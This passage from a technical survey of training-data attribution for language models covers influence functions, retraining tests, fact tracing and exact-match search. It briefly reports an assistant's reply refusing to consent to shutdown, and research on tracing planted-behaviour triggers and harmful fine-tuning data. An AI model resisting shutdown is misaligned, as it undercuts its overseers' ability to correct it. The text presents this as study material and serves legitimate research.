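Using the same seed for both runs removes much of this variation, because both models start from the same parameters and see the remaining documents in the same order. Small differences can still grow over a long run, and graphics processors do not always produce the same result twice. The comparison also covers only one seed, and with another the document's effect could be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

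One way to reduce the noise is to average the influence scores from several models trained on the same data. The survey also describes variants that need less computation, such as averaging over checkpoints of one model or over random dropout patterns, which switch off parts of the network.

Another response is to define influence over the distribution of models that the training procedure could produce. The simplest version compares averages over all seeds s.

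$$\bar\Delta(d) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\log p(y \mid x;\theta_{D,s})\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[\log p(y \mid x;\theta_{D\setminus d,\,s})\big]$$

Deng and colleagues argue that for neural networks, influence functions can predict only an average of this kind, not how removing a document would change one particular model. Using the average makes the definition more realistic, but it no longer describes a particular model. If a document raises the log-likelihood by 1 in one run out of a hundred and has no effect in the others, its average influence is 0.01. A publisher asking about the model that wrote a certain text needs to know whether that model came from the one unusual run.

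### Removing the highest-ranked group

Removing many documents at once produces a larger effect. If a hundred documents each contribute 0.007 and their effects add up, removing them lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7, which is fourteen times the standard deviation in the example. One or two retrained models may then be enough to detect this drop.

The researcher ranks the training documents by their scores for a fixed completion, retrains the model without the top k, and measures how far the completion's log-likelihood falls. Removing any hundred documents about American presidents might make "George Washington." less likely, so a good experiment repeats the test with random groups of the same size, groups of similar length and subject, and the top k from a simple search such as BM25. Removing the documents with the most negative scores should make the completion more likely.

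Even a clear fall in likelihood supports the scores only for the group as a whole, since ten of the hundred documents may account for all of it. If the likelihood doesn't change, the scores may be wrong, or enough similar documents may remain for the model to learn the same thing.

A related measure, brittleness, is the size of the smallest group of training documents whose removal changes the model's prediction, such as the next token after a given text. Nobody can try every group, so researchers use the influence scores to guide the search and assume that the scores of individual documents add up. If removing 40 documents changes "Washington" to "Jefferson", the smallest group has at most 40 documents, but a better search might find a group of five. Brittleness also depends on how likely the alternatives already were. If "Jefferson" was almost as likely as "Washington", a tiny change in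 log-likelihood is enough to change the prediction.

### The linear datamodelling score

The linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, tests the scores on random subsets of the training data. The researcher draws m subsets, S₁ to S_m, each with, for example, half of the documents, and trains a new model on each. For each subset, the predicted value g is the sum of its documents' influence scores, and the measured value f is the new model's log-likelihood for the same completion. The LDS is the Spearman correlation ρ between the predicted and measured values, which compares only how they rank the subsets.

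$$g(S_j) = \sum_{d \in S_j} I(d), \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[g(S_1),\dots,g(S_m)\big],\; \big[f(\theta_{S_1}),\dots,f(\theta_{S_m})\big]\Big)$$

Suppose there are four documents, A to D, with influence scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. They form six subsets of two documents.

| Subset | Predicted sum | Measured log-likelihood | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | −1.10 | 1 | 1 |
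| A, C | 0.6 | −1.25 | 2 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.4 | −1.20 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.3 | −1.40 | 4 | 4 |
| B, D | 0.1 | −1.60 | 5 | 6 |
| C, D | 0.0 | −1.50 | 6 | 5 |

Four subsets are off by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 4.

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 0.886$$

The correlation is high, although the predicted effects are too large. The predicted difference between the first and last subsets in the table is 0.7, but the measured difference is 0.4. Even multiplying every score by a hundred would not change the LDS. A researcher who cares about the size of the effects can also fit a straight line to the measured values as a function of the predicted ones. The slope here is 0.63, and it would be about 1 if the scores were the right size.

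Random seeds limit how high the LDS can be. If data and seed contribute equally to the variation between the retrained models, even perfect predictions would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.71. Training four models with different seeds on each subset and averaging their log-likelihoods would raise this limit to about 0.89. A low LDS is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how much of the variation comes from the seed.

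A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the top of the ranking is right either. The variance in log-likelihood that a document causes across random subsets is proportional to the square of its influence, so ten documents with an influence of 0.1 would contribute a tenth as much variance as 10,000 documents with an influence of 0.01. A method could therefore get a high LDS by scoring the many weak documents accurately, yet miss the ten that someone tracing the text wants to find. The LDS also assumes that the influence of a group of documents is the sum of their individual scores, which may not hold when the subsets leave out much of the data.

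The number of subsets need not grow with the size of the training data, but the test usually takes tens to hundreds of training runs. Deng and colleagues note that the only text-generating model in the original LDS experiments had about 300 million parameters.

### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues could not retrain their 8-billion-parameter model many times, so they relied on the tail-patch test. This test trains the final model for one more step on a retrieved document, using the same settings as pretraining, and measures the change in the probability of the completion for which the document was retrieved.

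$$\text{tail-patch}(d) = p(y \mid x;\,\theta^{+}) - p(y \mid x;\,\theta)$$

They reset the model before testing each document, then averaged the result over the ten highest-ranked documents for each question and over all the questions. On average, training on a sentence chosen by their version of TRAK made the right answer slightly less likely.

The test measures the effect of adding a document at the end of training, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Another step on a document that the model has already learned changes little, even if the model would not have produced the answer without it. To first order, and ignoring the optimiser's corrections, one step changes the log-likelihood in proportion to the plain gradient product, so the test favours methods that compare gradients at the final parameters. This test, too, needs a comparison with random documents, because random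 passages had large effects in the literature experiment by Berdoz and colleagues.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

Some of the most critical results come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They used LoRA to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on data that contained known groups of examples. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful reply was itself harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct results for Llama 2. The last column shows results for a method that compares the model's internal states for two texts without using gradients.

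| Harmful share of the data | Plain gradient products | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

With 8 per cent harmful data, a random choice would succeed 8 per cent of the time, so all three gradient-based methods did worse than chance. On Mistral, they scored between 10 and 21 per cent. The methods also struggled to find examples with the same emotion label, or the same trigger phrase for a planted behaviour, when there were several labels or phrases to tell apart. On simple arithmetic problems, however, they found an example of the right type at least 94 per cent of the time.

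These tests check whether a method finds the expected examples, since Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples had the most influence on the harmful replies. For a reply about insider trading, DataInf ranked an answer about recycling paper first. That ranking may be correct, because both texts are numbered lists and the log-likelihood of the whole reply includes the format. Only retraining without the recycling example could show whether it mattered. The researchers also fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. On two of the three datasets, the examples selected using internal states gave higher accuracy, but this measures accuracy on a whole task, not the likelihood of one reply.

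Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures. The first is that the curvature correction has almost no effect. They argue that when the curvature matrix H has low rank, the inverse of H + λI is close to I/λ, where λ is the damping term, so the method reduces to plain gradient products. LiSSA and plain gradient products did give similar results in their experiments. But the approximation requires damping much larger than the curvature, which low rank does not guarantee. With a damping of 0.1, for example, a direction with a curvature of 10 should be scaled by 0.099, but I/λ scales it by 10.

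Their second explanation is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, as they found that the accuracy of the gradient-based methods changed erratically between checkpoints. Their third is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and fine-tuning it on harmful data both moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13. The harmless data hardly affected how often it complied with harmful requests, but the harmful data raised compliance by 91 percentage points. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because the inner product in an influence score depends on the direction of the movement, which the distance does not measure.

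### When finding the source and removing it give different results

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and methods that don't use gradients often did as well as those that do, or better. The benchmark mainly measures how useful the scores are in applications, because the researchers considered leave-one-out tests and the LDS to require too much computation. They also ran some retraining tests, and the methods that did well in these sometimes differed from those that did well at search.

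In the test on facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced answers in the fine-tuning data, for example changing Italy to Canada, until the models gave the false answers to new questions. They then removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each altered name, retrained, and counted how often the false answers remained. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its second column gives the share of the altered examples that ranked in the top 50.

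| Method | Altered examples found | False answers remaining after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal states | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Plain gradient products | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Gradient products with unit normalisation | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 23.0% |

Internal states and normalised gradients found almost the same share of the altered examples, but removing the examples chosen by normalised gradients had a much larger effect. These results can differ partly because the share found is counted over the top 50 examples, while the removal test uses only the top ten. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Llama model, normalised gradients again did best, leaving 10.2 per cent of the false answers, compared with 28.3 per cent for internal states.

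A similar difference appeared in toxicity filtering. On the 8-billion-parameter model, similarity of internal states detected unsafe examples almost perfectly, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.989, compared with 0.627 for LESS. But after the researchers removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained, the model filtered with LESS complied with 55.3 per cent of the requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 74.0 per cent for the model filtered by similarity.

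These retraining results are encouraging for gradient-based methods, but they have gaps. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five sets of generated answers but do not report a range over training seeds, and their tables have no row for removing random examples. The fact test included only questions that the original model had answered falsely every time, so retraining on unchanged data could also have lowered the rate of false answers. They counted newly generated answers, so the results do not give the change in log-likelihood of a fixed completion.

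The choice of text to explain also affected the results, as it had for Pan and colleagues. In the main toxicity tests, the researchers explained reference labels supplied with the data. When they instead explained the unsafe replies of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS's detection score on one dataset fell from 0.724 to 0.006.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the direction of influence scores more closely. They studied why a fine-tuned model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. They measured the average log-likelihood of suitable replies to 300 such questions. They scored the fine-tuning data with EK-FAC, selected the 2.5 per cent predicted to help most and the 2.5 per cent predicted to harm most, and either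 deleted those examples or doubled their weight. They used the same data order in every run and repeated the interventions with random examples.

Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, neither deleting the selected training data nor giving it extra weight reliably changed the likelihood as the scores predicted. The effects were often no larger than those for randomly selected data and sometimes had the wrong sign. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent relationship between the size of the change in weight and its effect.

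Rewriting the selected examples had much clearer effects. The models declined to answer more often when Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the responses with refusals, and less often when they replaced them with direct answers. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. They found a similar pattern when they used refusals of harmful requests as the target. The table gives the results for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters on one set of harmful prompts. A higher score is safer, and the original model scored 0.792.

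| Change | Examples predicted to help | Examples predicted to harm | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting them | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Doubling their weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewriting them as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewriting them as compliant answers | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the helpful examples should have lowered the score and deleting the harmful ones should have raised it, but both deletions gave the same result. In the last row, rewriting random examples worked almost as well as rewriting the selected ones, so most of that effect came from the rewriting. Selection made more difference on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the score was 0.416 for rewritten helpful examples and 0.631 for random ones.

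As Luo and colleagues point out, rewriting an example does not test whether its influence score is correct, because it replaces the gradient used to compute the score. Deleting examples or giving them extra weight does test this, but the researchers measured the model's behaviour, whereas the scores predict a change in log-likelihood. A refusal might rise in probability from 0.30 to 0.33 and still not be the most likely reply. The experiment is strong evidence against using these scores to change behaviour by deleting examples. Testing whether the scores were also wrong about the likelihood would require measuring the log-likelihood of the original 300 replies in each retrained model.

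### Better curvature, the training run and larger groups

Researchers who defend influence functions often blame their failures on poor approximations of the curvature matrix. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function and found it competitive with iterative methods that need much more computation. In *DATE-LM*'s test on facts, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left 14.8 per cent of the false answers on the smaller Llama model, compared with 19.4 per cent for DataInf and 24.1 per cent for plain gradient products. A better approximation of the curvature therefore seems to help. However, unit normalisation without any curvature correction did even better, and Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC in the experiment where deletion failed.

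The evidence is stronger for methods that follow the training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed one training example from a single step, kept the rest of the run unchanged, and measured the loss on other examples at the end of training. This is a leave-one-out test for one particular run, and for language models it measures the quantity that the scores are meant to predict.

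In these tests, the largest avoidable error came from the optimiser. Earlier formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Removing an example changes both averages, so it affects the size of later steps as well as their direction. The newer method, AdamW-influence, includes these effects. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured changes in likelihood.

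| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Much of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of a removal as linear. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, so the linear approximation becomes less accurate, and the errors accumulate over later steps. In tests on small image classifiers, the scores became almost perfect for examples removed shortly before the end of training. They will probably be much less accurate for an early document in a long run.

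Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example that requires no retraining. On the image classifiers, its correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If this also holds for large language models, researchers could use the estimate to flag scores that are probably unreliable. However, the largest language model in the study has 1 billion parameters, and the correlations compare only the order of the effects.

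Another reply to the critics is to test groups of examples, whose combined effects are easier to separate from noise. Ladhak and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, who studied Wikipedia facts, all found that removing groups ranked by influence had larger effects than removing the alternatives they tested. Luo and colleagues also tested groups but got negative results, so group size alone cannot explain the disagreement. The successful experiments targeted narrow features, such as one grammatical rule or a swapped name. Luo and colleagues studied declining to answer, a broader behaviour that many examples can teach, and deleting 2.5 per cent of the data may leave plenty of them.

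### Whether different methods agree

Agreement between several methods might be a reason to trust a ranking more, even without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares twelve methods across seven base models and five fine-tuning datasets, with 1,000 random training documents per combination. The methods use gradients, internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or shared words. Methods that use the same kind of information generally agreed more with each other, while agreement across different kinds was low. This pattern was stable across models.

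The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods were of the same kind. Across different kinds, it exceeded 65 per cent only between word-based and embedding-based methods. Gradient similarity and a curvature-corrected influence function predicted each other's pairwise rankings well, but the average correlation between their full rankings was negligible. The authors interpret this to mean that the two methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the whole ranking.

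A more likely explanation seems to be that the study fitted a separate predictor for each test text, and this predictor could only keep the first method's order or reverse it. If τ is the Kendall correlation, which measures how often two rankings put pairs in the same order, the predictor's accuracy is roughly as follows.

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero, the two methods probably agree for some texts and rank the documents in nearly opposite orders for others. Anyone substituting one method for the other would need to know which case applies to a given text.

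If the methods are supposed to estimate the same effect, disagreement between them shows that at least some of the rankings are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rankings are right, because two gradient-based methods can share an error. The study did not retrain models without the selected documents, so it cannot show which methods were right.

### Checking a published claim of attribution

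The following points help in judging a claim that certain documents influenced a text.

1. The researchers should give the exact prompt and completion, and measure the log-likelihood of that same completion before and after the change to the training data.
2. They should say whether the model generated the completion or someone supplied it.
3. The experiment should use the model that wrote the text, or explain why results from another model apply to it.
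4. There should be a retraining test, or at least a tail-patch test if retraining is too expensive. A list of plausible passages is not enough.
5. The effect should exceed that of removing or adding random documents of similar length and subject, and the documents found by BM25.
6. The report should give the variation between training seeds, and say whether the claim concerns one model or an average over many.
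7. A claim about one document needs evidence about that document, since a test on a group of a thousand does not provide it.
8. A claim about how much a document contributed needs measured changes in log-likelihood, because a rank correlation only checks the order.
9. The researchers should name every method they tried, including those that did not support the claim.

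## Why influential documents often do not state what the model said

Contributive attribution means finding the documents that made a text more likely, while corroborative attribution means finding documents that support its claims. In tests on facts, a method that does well at one can do badly at the other.

### Early tests of fact tracing

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, defined fact tracing as finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual claim. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name left out. They tested only facts that the model got wrong before this training and answered correctly afterward, and they treated every training sentence that expressed a tested fact as a source for it.

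To save computation, they ranked only a few hundred candidates for each question: all the sources, the 100 sentences that BM25 ranked highest, 100 random sentences with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. They repeated the test with invented facts about numbered entities, which could not have been in the model's earlier training data. Each entity had several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that a word search would find fewer matches. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the first source.

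| Method | Wikipedia facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 1.000 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.643 | 0.996 |

BM25 performed best on real facts even though it doesn't use the model and would return the same list for one that had never seen Wikipedia. The small candidate set also helped the other methods, because searching the whole corpus would have added more wrong sentences for them to rank too high but would not have changed BM25's result.

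On invented facts, TracIn did better than BM25. Sources made up 99.5 per cent of TracIn's ten highest-ranked sentences, compared with 52 per cent of BM25's. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. The model may have partly learned the real facts before fine-tuning, because its original training data included all of Wikipedia. Real questions also share more words with their sources. The second test changed both conditions at once, so it does not show which mattered more.

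Another result supports the first explanation. TracIn's score on Wikipedia facts rose from 0.486 to 0.624 when the researchers used gradients from checkpoints of the original pretraining, before the fine-tuning meant to teach the facts. Those gradients cannot reflect what happened during fine-tuning. They probably worked better because the model still had more to learn from the sentences.

### Searching all of C4

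Chang and colleagues made the same comparison on a much larger scale, with their 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of C4. They also searched the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, annotated to show which ones support each fact. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the first supporting passage and the result of the tail-patch test, which is the average change in the answer's probability, in percentage points, after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

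| Passages chosen by | C4, rank score | C4, change in probability | Wikipedia, rank score | Wikipedia, change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54 | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 | 0.365 | +0.90 |
| Annotation as supporting the fact | – | – | – | +0.52 |

On C4, BM25 placed a supporting passage among the top ten for 84.5 per cent of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5 per cent. But in the tail-patch test, TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's. Part of this advantage arises because the test favours methods like TrackStar.

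The last row is harder to dismiss because no influence method chose the annotated sentences. Training on them still raised the answer's probability less than training on TrackStar's choices, many of which don't state the fact. Chang and colleagues got the same result with two other wordings of the questions, and when they counted only the highest-ranked sentence for each fact. They add that it is similar to what Park and colleagues found for facts learned in fine-tuning.

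The size of the difference depends on whether the model has already learned the fact. For facts the model answered correctly, the annotated sentences raised the probability by 0.32 points and TrackStar's raised it by 0.69, more than twice as much. For facts it got wrong, the increases were 1.10 and 1.42. A sentence that states a fact has a larger effect on a model that has not learned it, and a test at the end of training misses much of that effect.

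### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues also examined the passages TrackStar retrieved from C4. For facts whose two entities were named together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 per cent of the retrieved passages supported the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least part of one of the names. Across all facts, 62 per cent of the retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that most of their top-ranked sentences did not mention both entities in the fact.

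The model seems to learn general expectations about names and places from some passages. It was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the right answer was Addis Ababa. The highest-ranked passage is about a professor with the same first name who writes about human rights in Ethiopia, and the next is a comment on a song by another Alemayehu. Neither mentions Shumye. The model may have guessed the Ethiopian capital from an Ethiopian name, in which case these passages explain the answer better than a biography of Shumye that it had never learned.

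Other passages match only part of the question. For the completion that Thompson River is in Canada, the top passage advertises a painting by a "Thompson River artist" and mentions the Canadian First Nations. For the completion that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage is about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. This passage shares only the naming relation with the question, and the model may have learned from it that places are often named after people.

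A passage may also support an answer through several steps of reasoning. The model gave Dutch as the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess but doesn't state it. Akyürek and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model learns that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a text that only mentions Honolulu. Their annotations for Wikipedia mostly cover literal statements, so a method gets no credit for finding the indirect source.

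Facts learned early in training cause a different problem, because their gradients have shrunk by the end. When asked where the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the model answered Germany, but the top-ranked passage is a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Unit normalisation restores a gradient's length but not its earlier direction. The remaining gradient reflects what the model has yet to learn from the passage, which may be a conductor's name or a concert date.

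Support can also be spread over many documents. Suppose 1,000 passages state a fact, and each raises the log-likelihood of the answer by 0.007, for a total of 7. A passage that doesn't state the fact but contributes 0.01 would outrank each of them, although together they contribute 700 times as much. Even a perfect ranking of individual documents would therefore hide where the model learned the fact.

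Finally, some results are noise, such as the podcast about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was formed. Grosse and colleagues often found that a passage looked irrelevant when almost all of its influence came from a few tokens. To detect this, they divided the Euclidean length of the vector of token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values.

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

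The ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence and 0.1 if 100 tokens share it equally. The researchers excluded passages with a ratio above two thirds from most of their examples, but they do not know whether such passages are errors or real influences that make no sense to a human reader.

### A few strong passages and many weak ones

Grosse and colleagues measured how widely influence was spread by scoring more than 5 million passages for each of several completions and looking at the 500 highest scores. For most completions, the density of these scores followed a power law above some cutoff.

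$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

For the assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, the exponent α was 2.28. Doubling the score threshold therefore leaves about 41 per cent of the passages that met the original one, whereas almost none would remain in the tail of a bell curve. Very influential passages are rare, but less rare than a bell curve would predict, and searching only part of the data can easily miss the strongest.

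In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the completion. The rest was spread over a huge number of passages with tiny scores. As the researchers point out, this measure is crude because it ignores negative influence. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a typical reply has only one source or a few.

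Recited text is an exception. The researchers chose six famous quotations, including the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, and found the exact words in the most influential passages for each one. In the assistant's ordinary replies, they found no clear copying of whole sentences or of the flow of ideas in a paragraph. Since their method could detect copied text, this is some evidence that the ordinary replies were not copied, although the model may have memorised text in ways that are harder to see.

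### More abstract matches in larger models

The smallest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 810 million parameters, often seemed to respond to single words. For a completion that solved a school problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, one influential passage for this model came from a court case about the clips that held an elevator car. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage solved a trigonometry problem, and the next calculated the average number of friends in a small group.

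The shutdown reply shows the same change. For the small model, the passages were about bishops in the American colonies and about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the large model, the top passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks why the crew cannot stay, and another was about a man nearly dying of thirst in the desert. None of these passages states what the assistant said, but the last two share the reply's theme of wanting to go on living.

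Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating characters and behaviour described in its training data. They found no influential passages about complex plans, which they call weak evidence against planning. However, if the model had learned to plan from a great many texts, no single text would need to rank as highly influential.

Chang and colleagues found that influential passages state the fact more often as models grow and train for longer. This seems to conflict with the trend towards abstraction, but both results could come from larger models responding more to meaning and less to wording. A passage close in meaning to a factual answer will often state the fact, but one close in meaning to a plea for survival may tell a different story, such as one about a man and a snake. Even in the small model, Grosse and colleagues often found the information needed for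 a simple factual completion among the 100 most influential passages.

### When a supporting sentence has the wrong word order

A document can also state a fact exactly but have little influence because of its word order. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the influential passages for "George Washington." put a phrase like "first President of the United States" before his name, not after it. They tested this with an invented fact, using the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

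Training sentences that mentioned the office before the name had consistently high influence, even when the researchers changed the wording. Sentences that began with the name had much less. This influence did not fall when the researchers deleted the part about the presidency, so it seems to have come from the name alone. Order also mattered for translation. One influential text gave English sentences followed by their Chinese translations and scored 0.116. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for Chinese text alone.

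The researchers suggest that a model's lower layers process the words it has already read, while its upper layers form its predictions. Learning to predict "George Washington" after a mention of his office would then change different parameters from learning to predict the office after his name. This could also make influence methods look less accurate at fact tracing, because a benchmark normally counts a supporting sentence as a source regardless of the order in which it states the fact.

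Grosse and colleagues tested influence functions but did not train a model on the reversed sentences, so they do not rule out that a full training run could connect the two directions.

### Facts and procedures

Influential documents state the answer less often for reasoning questions than for factual ones. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to score the influence of 5 million pretraining documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope between two points. They then searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answer.

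| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | Two questions | None |

The data contained at least partial answers to some of the mathematical questions. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in documents that had not ranked in the top 500. They found a complete answer for only one of the 20, so the comparison with factual questions is uneven.

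The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the questions about slopes, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for the calculation in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. One document contained a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on another well, as one would expect if the model had learned a general method from it. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Some of the correlation came from the way the answers set out their steps, but the researchers attribute most of it to the procedure for solving the problem.

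To compare short answers with long ones, they divided each influence score by the negative log-likelihood of the answer.

$$\frac{I(d)}{-\log p(y \mid x)}$$

By this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. The scores for factual questions also varied more, which suggests they depend more on whether the sample includes a few specific documents.

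The study's main weakness is its sample, which covers only a small part of the pretraining data. The models may have relied on rare documents with worked answers that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view. The study also left out the influence of fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers.

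The lower figure for facts in the larger model does not show that larger models depend less on stated facts. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the larger model was asked about more obscure facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

### Searching for the source directly

Someone who wants to know where a claim appears in the training data can search for it without estimating influence. *DataDignity* does this with a ranking model. FakeWiki contains 3,537 invented articles, each with five short questions. Li and colleagues trained the ranking model on nine language models' answers to questions on 80 per cent of the articles, using the decoys as examples of wrong sources, and tested it on the rest.

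They also disguised the questions, which made word matching harder. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a correct source ranked in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best ordinary retrieval method | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
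| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |

The ranking model did better in every row, but for indirect questions it still failed to find the source more than 80% of the time. It also needs training examples with known sources, which nobody has for an ordinary pretraining corpus.

A second method, SteerFuse, needs no such training and is closer to an influence score. It estimates how the log-likelihood of the answer would change if the model's internal state h were pushed towards v_D, the model's average state when reading document D. For a small push of size β, the part of the change that depends on the document is as follows.

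$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x) \approx \beta\, g^{\top} v_D, \qquad g = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To avoid computing g, Li and colleagues kept only the part that raises the logits of the answer's tokens and dropped the part for competing tokens. They combined this with a comparison of text embeddings. The combined method found the source in 42.3 per cent of cases on average, but most of the benefit of combining came from the embeddings. Even the exact formula would measure the effect of reading a document, not of having trained on it.

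FakeWiki tests whether a document supports the answer, not whether it influenced it, so it would count a decoy as a mistake even if the decoy had raised the answer's likelihood by making an invented name more familiar to the model. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim" and intend the method to give human reviewers a short list to inspect.

Exact copying is easier to check. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public system that compares a reply with the model's entire training data. For the largest model it supports, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, that data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, including fine-tuning data. The system takes about 4.5 seconds to check a reply of 450 tokens.

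The search is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the reply, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in this list. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough. The program does this for every word of the reply in parallel and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

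Most matches are ordinary phrases, so the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which favours long matches and rare words. For a reply of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It shows up to ten documents for each match, ranked with BM25 by relevance to the whole conversation.

In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system found the same words on a web page that the user could use to check the fact. In another, the model's solution to a contest problem included the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the system found the same calculation in the fine-tuning data. This match is weak evidence of where the model learned the calculation, because a model that had learned the formula from other examples could have written the same line.

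A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without them. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the documents as causes of the reply or as evidence for it. A page can contain the same sentence in order to deny it. The system also cannot find a source that the model paraphrased, and a phrase with no highlight may still occur in the data, since the system shows only some of the matches.

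### A defect of the methods or a fact about learning

Influential documents often don't state the fact that a model generated. The methods may be failing to find the documents the model learned the fact from, or models may learn much of what they generate from documents that don't state it.

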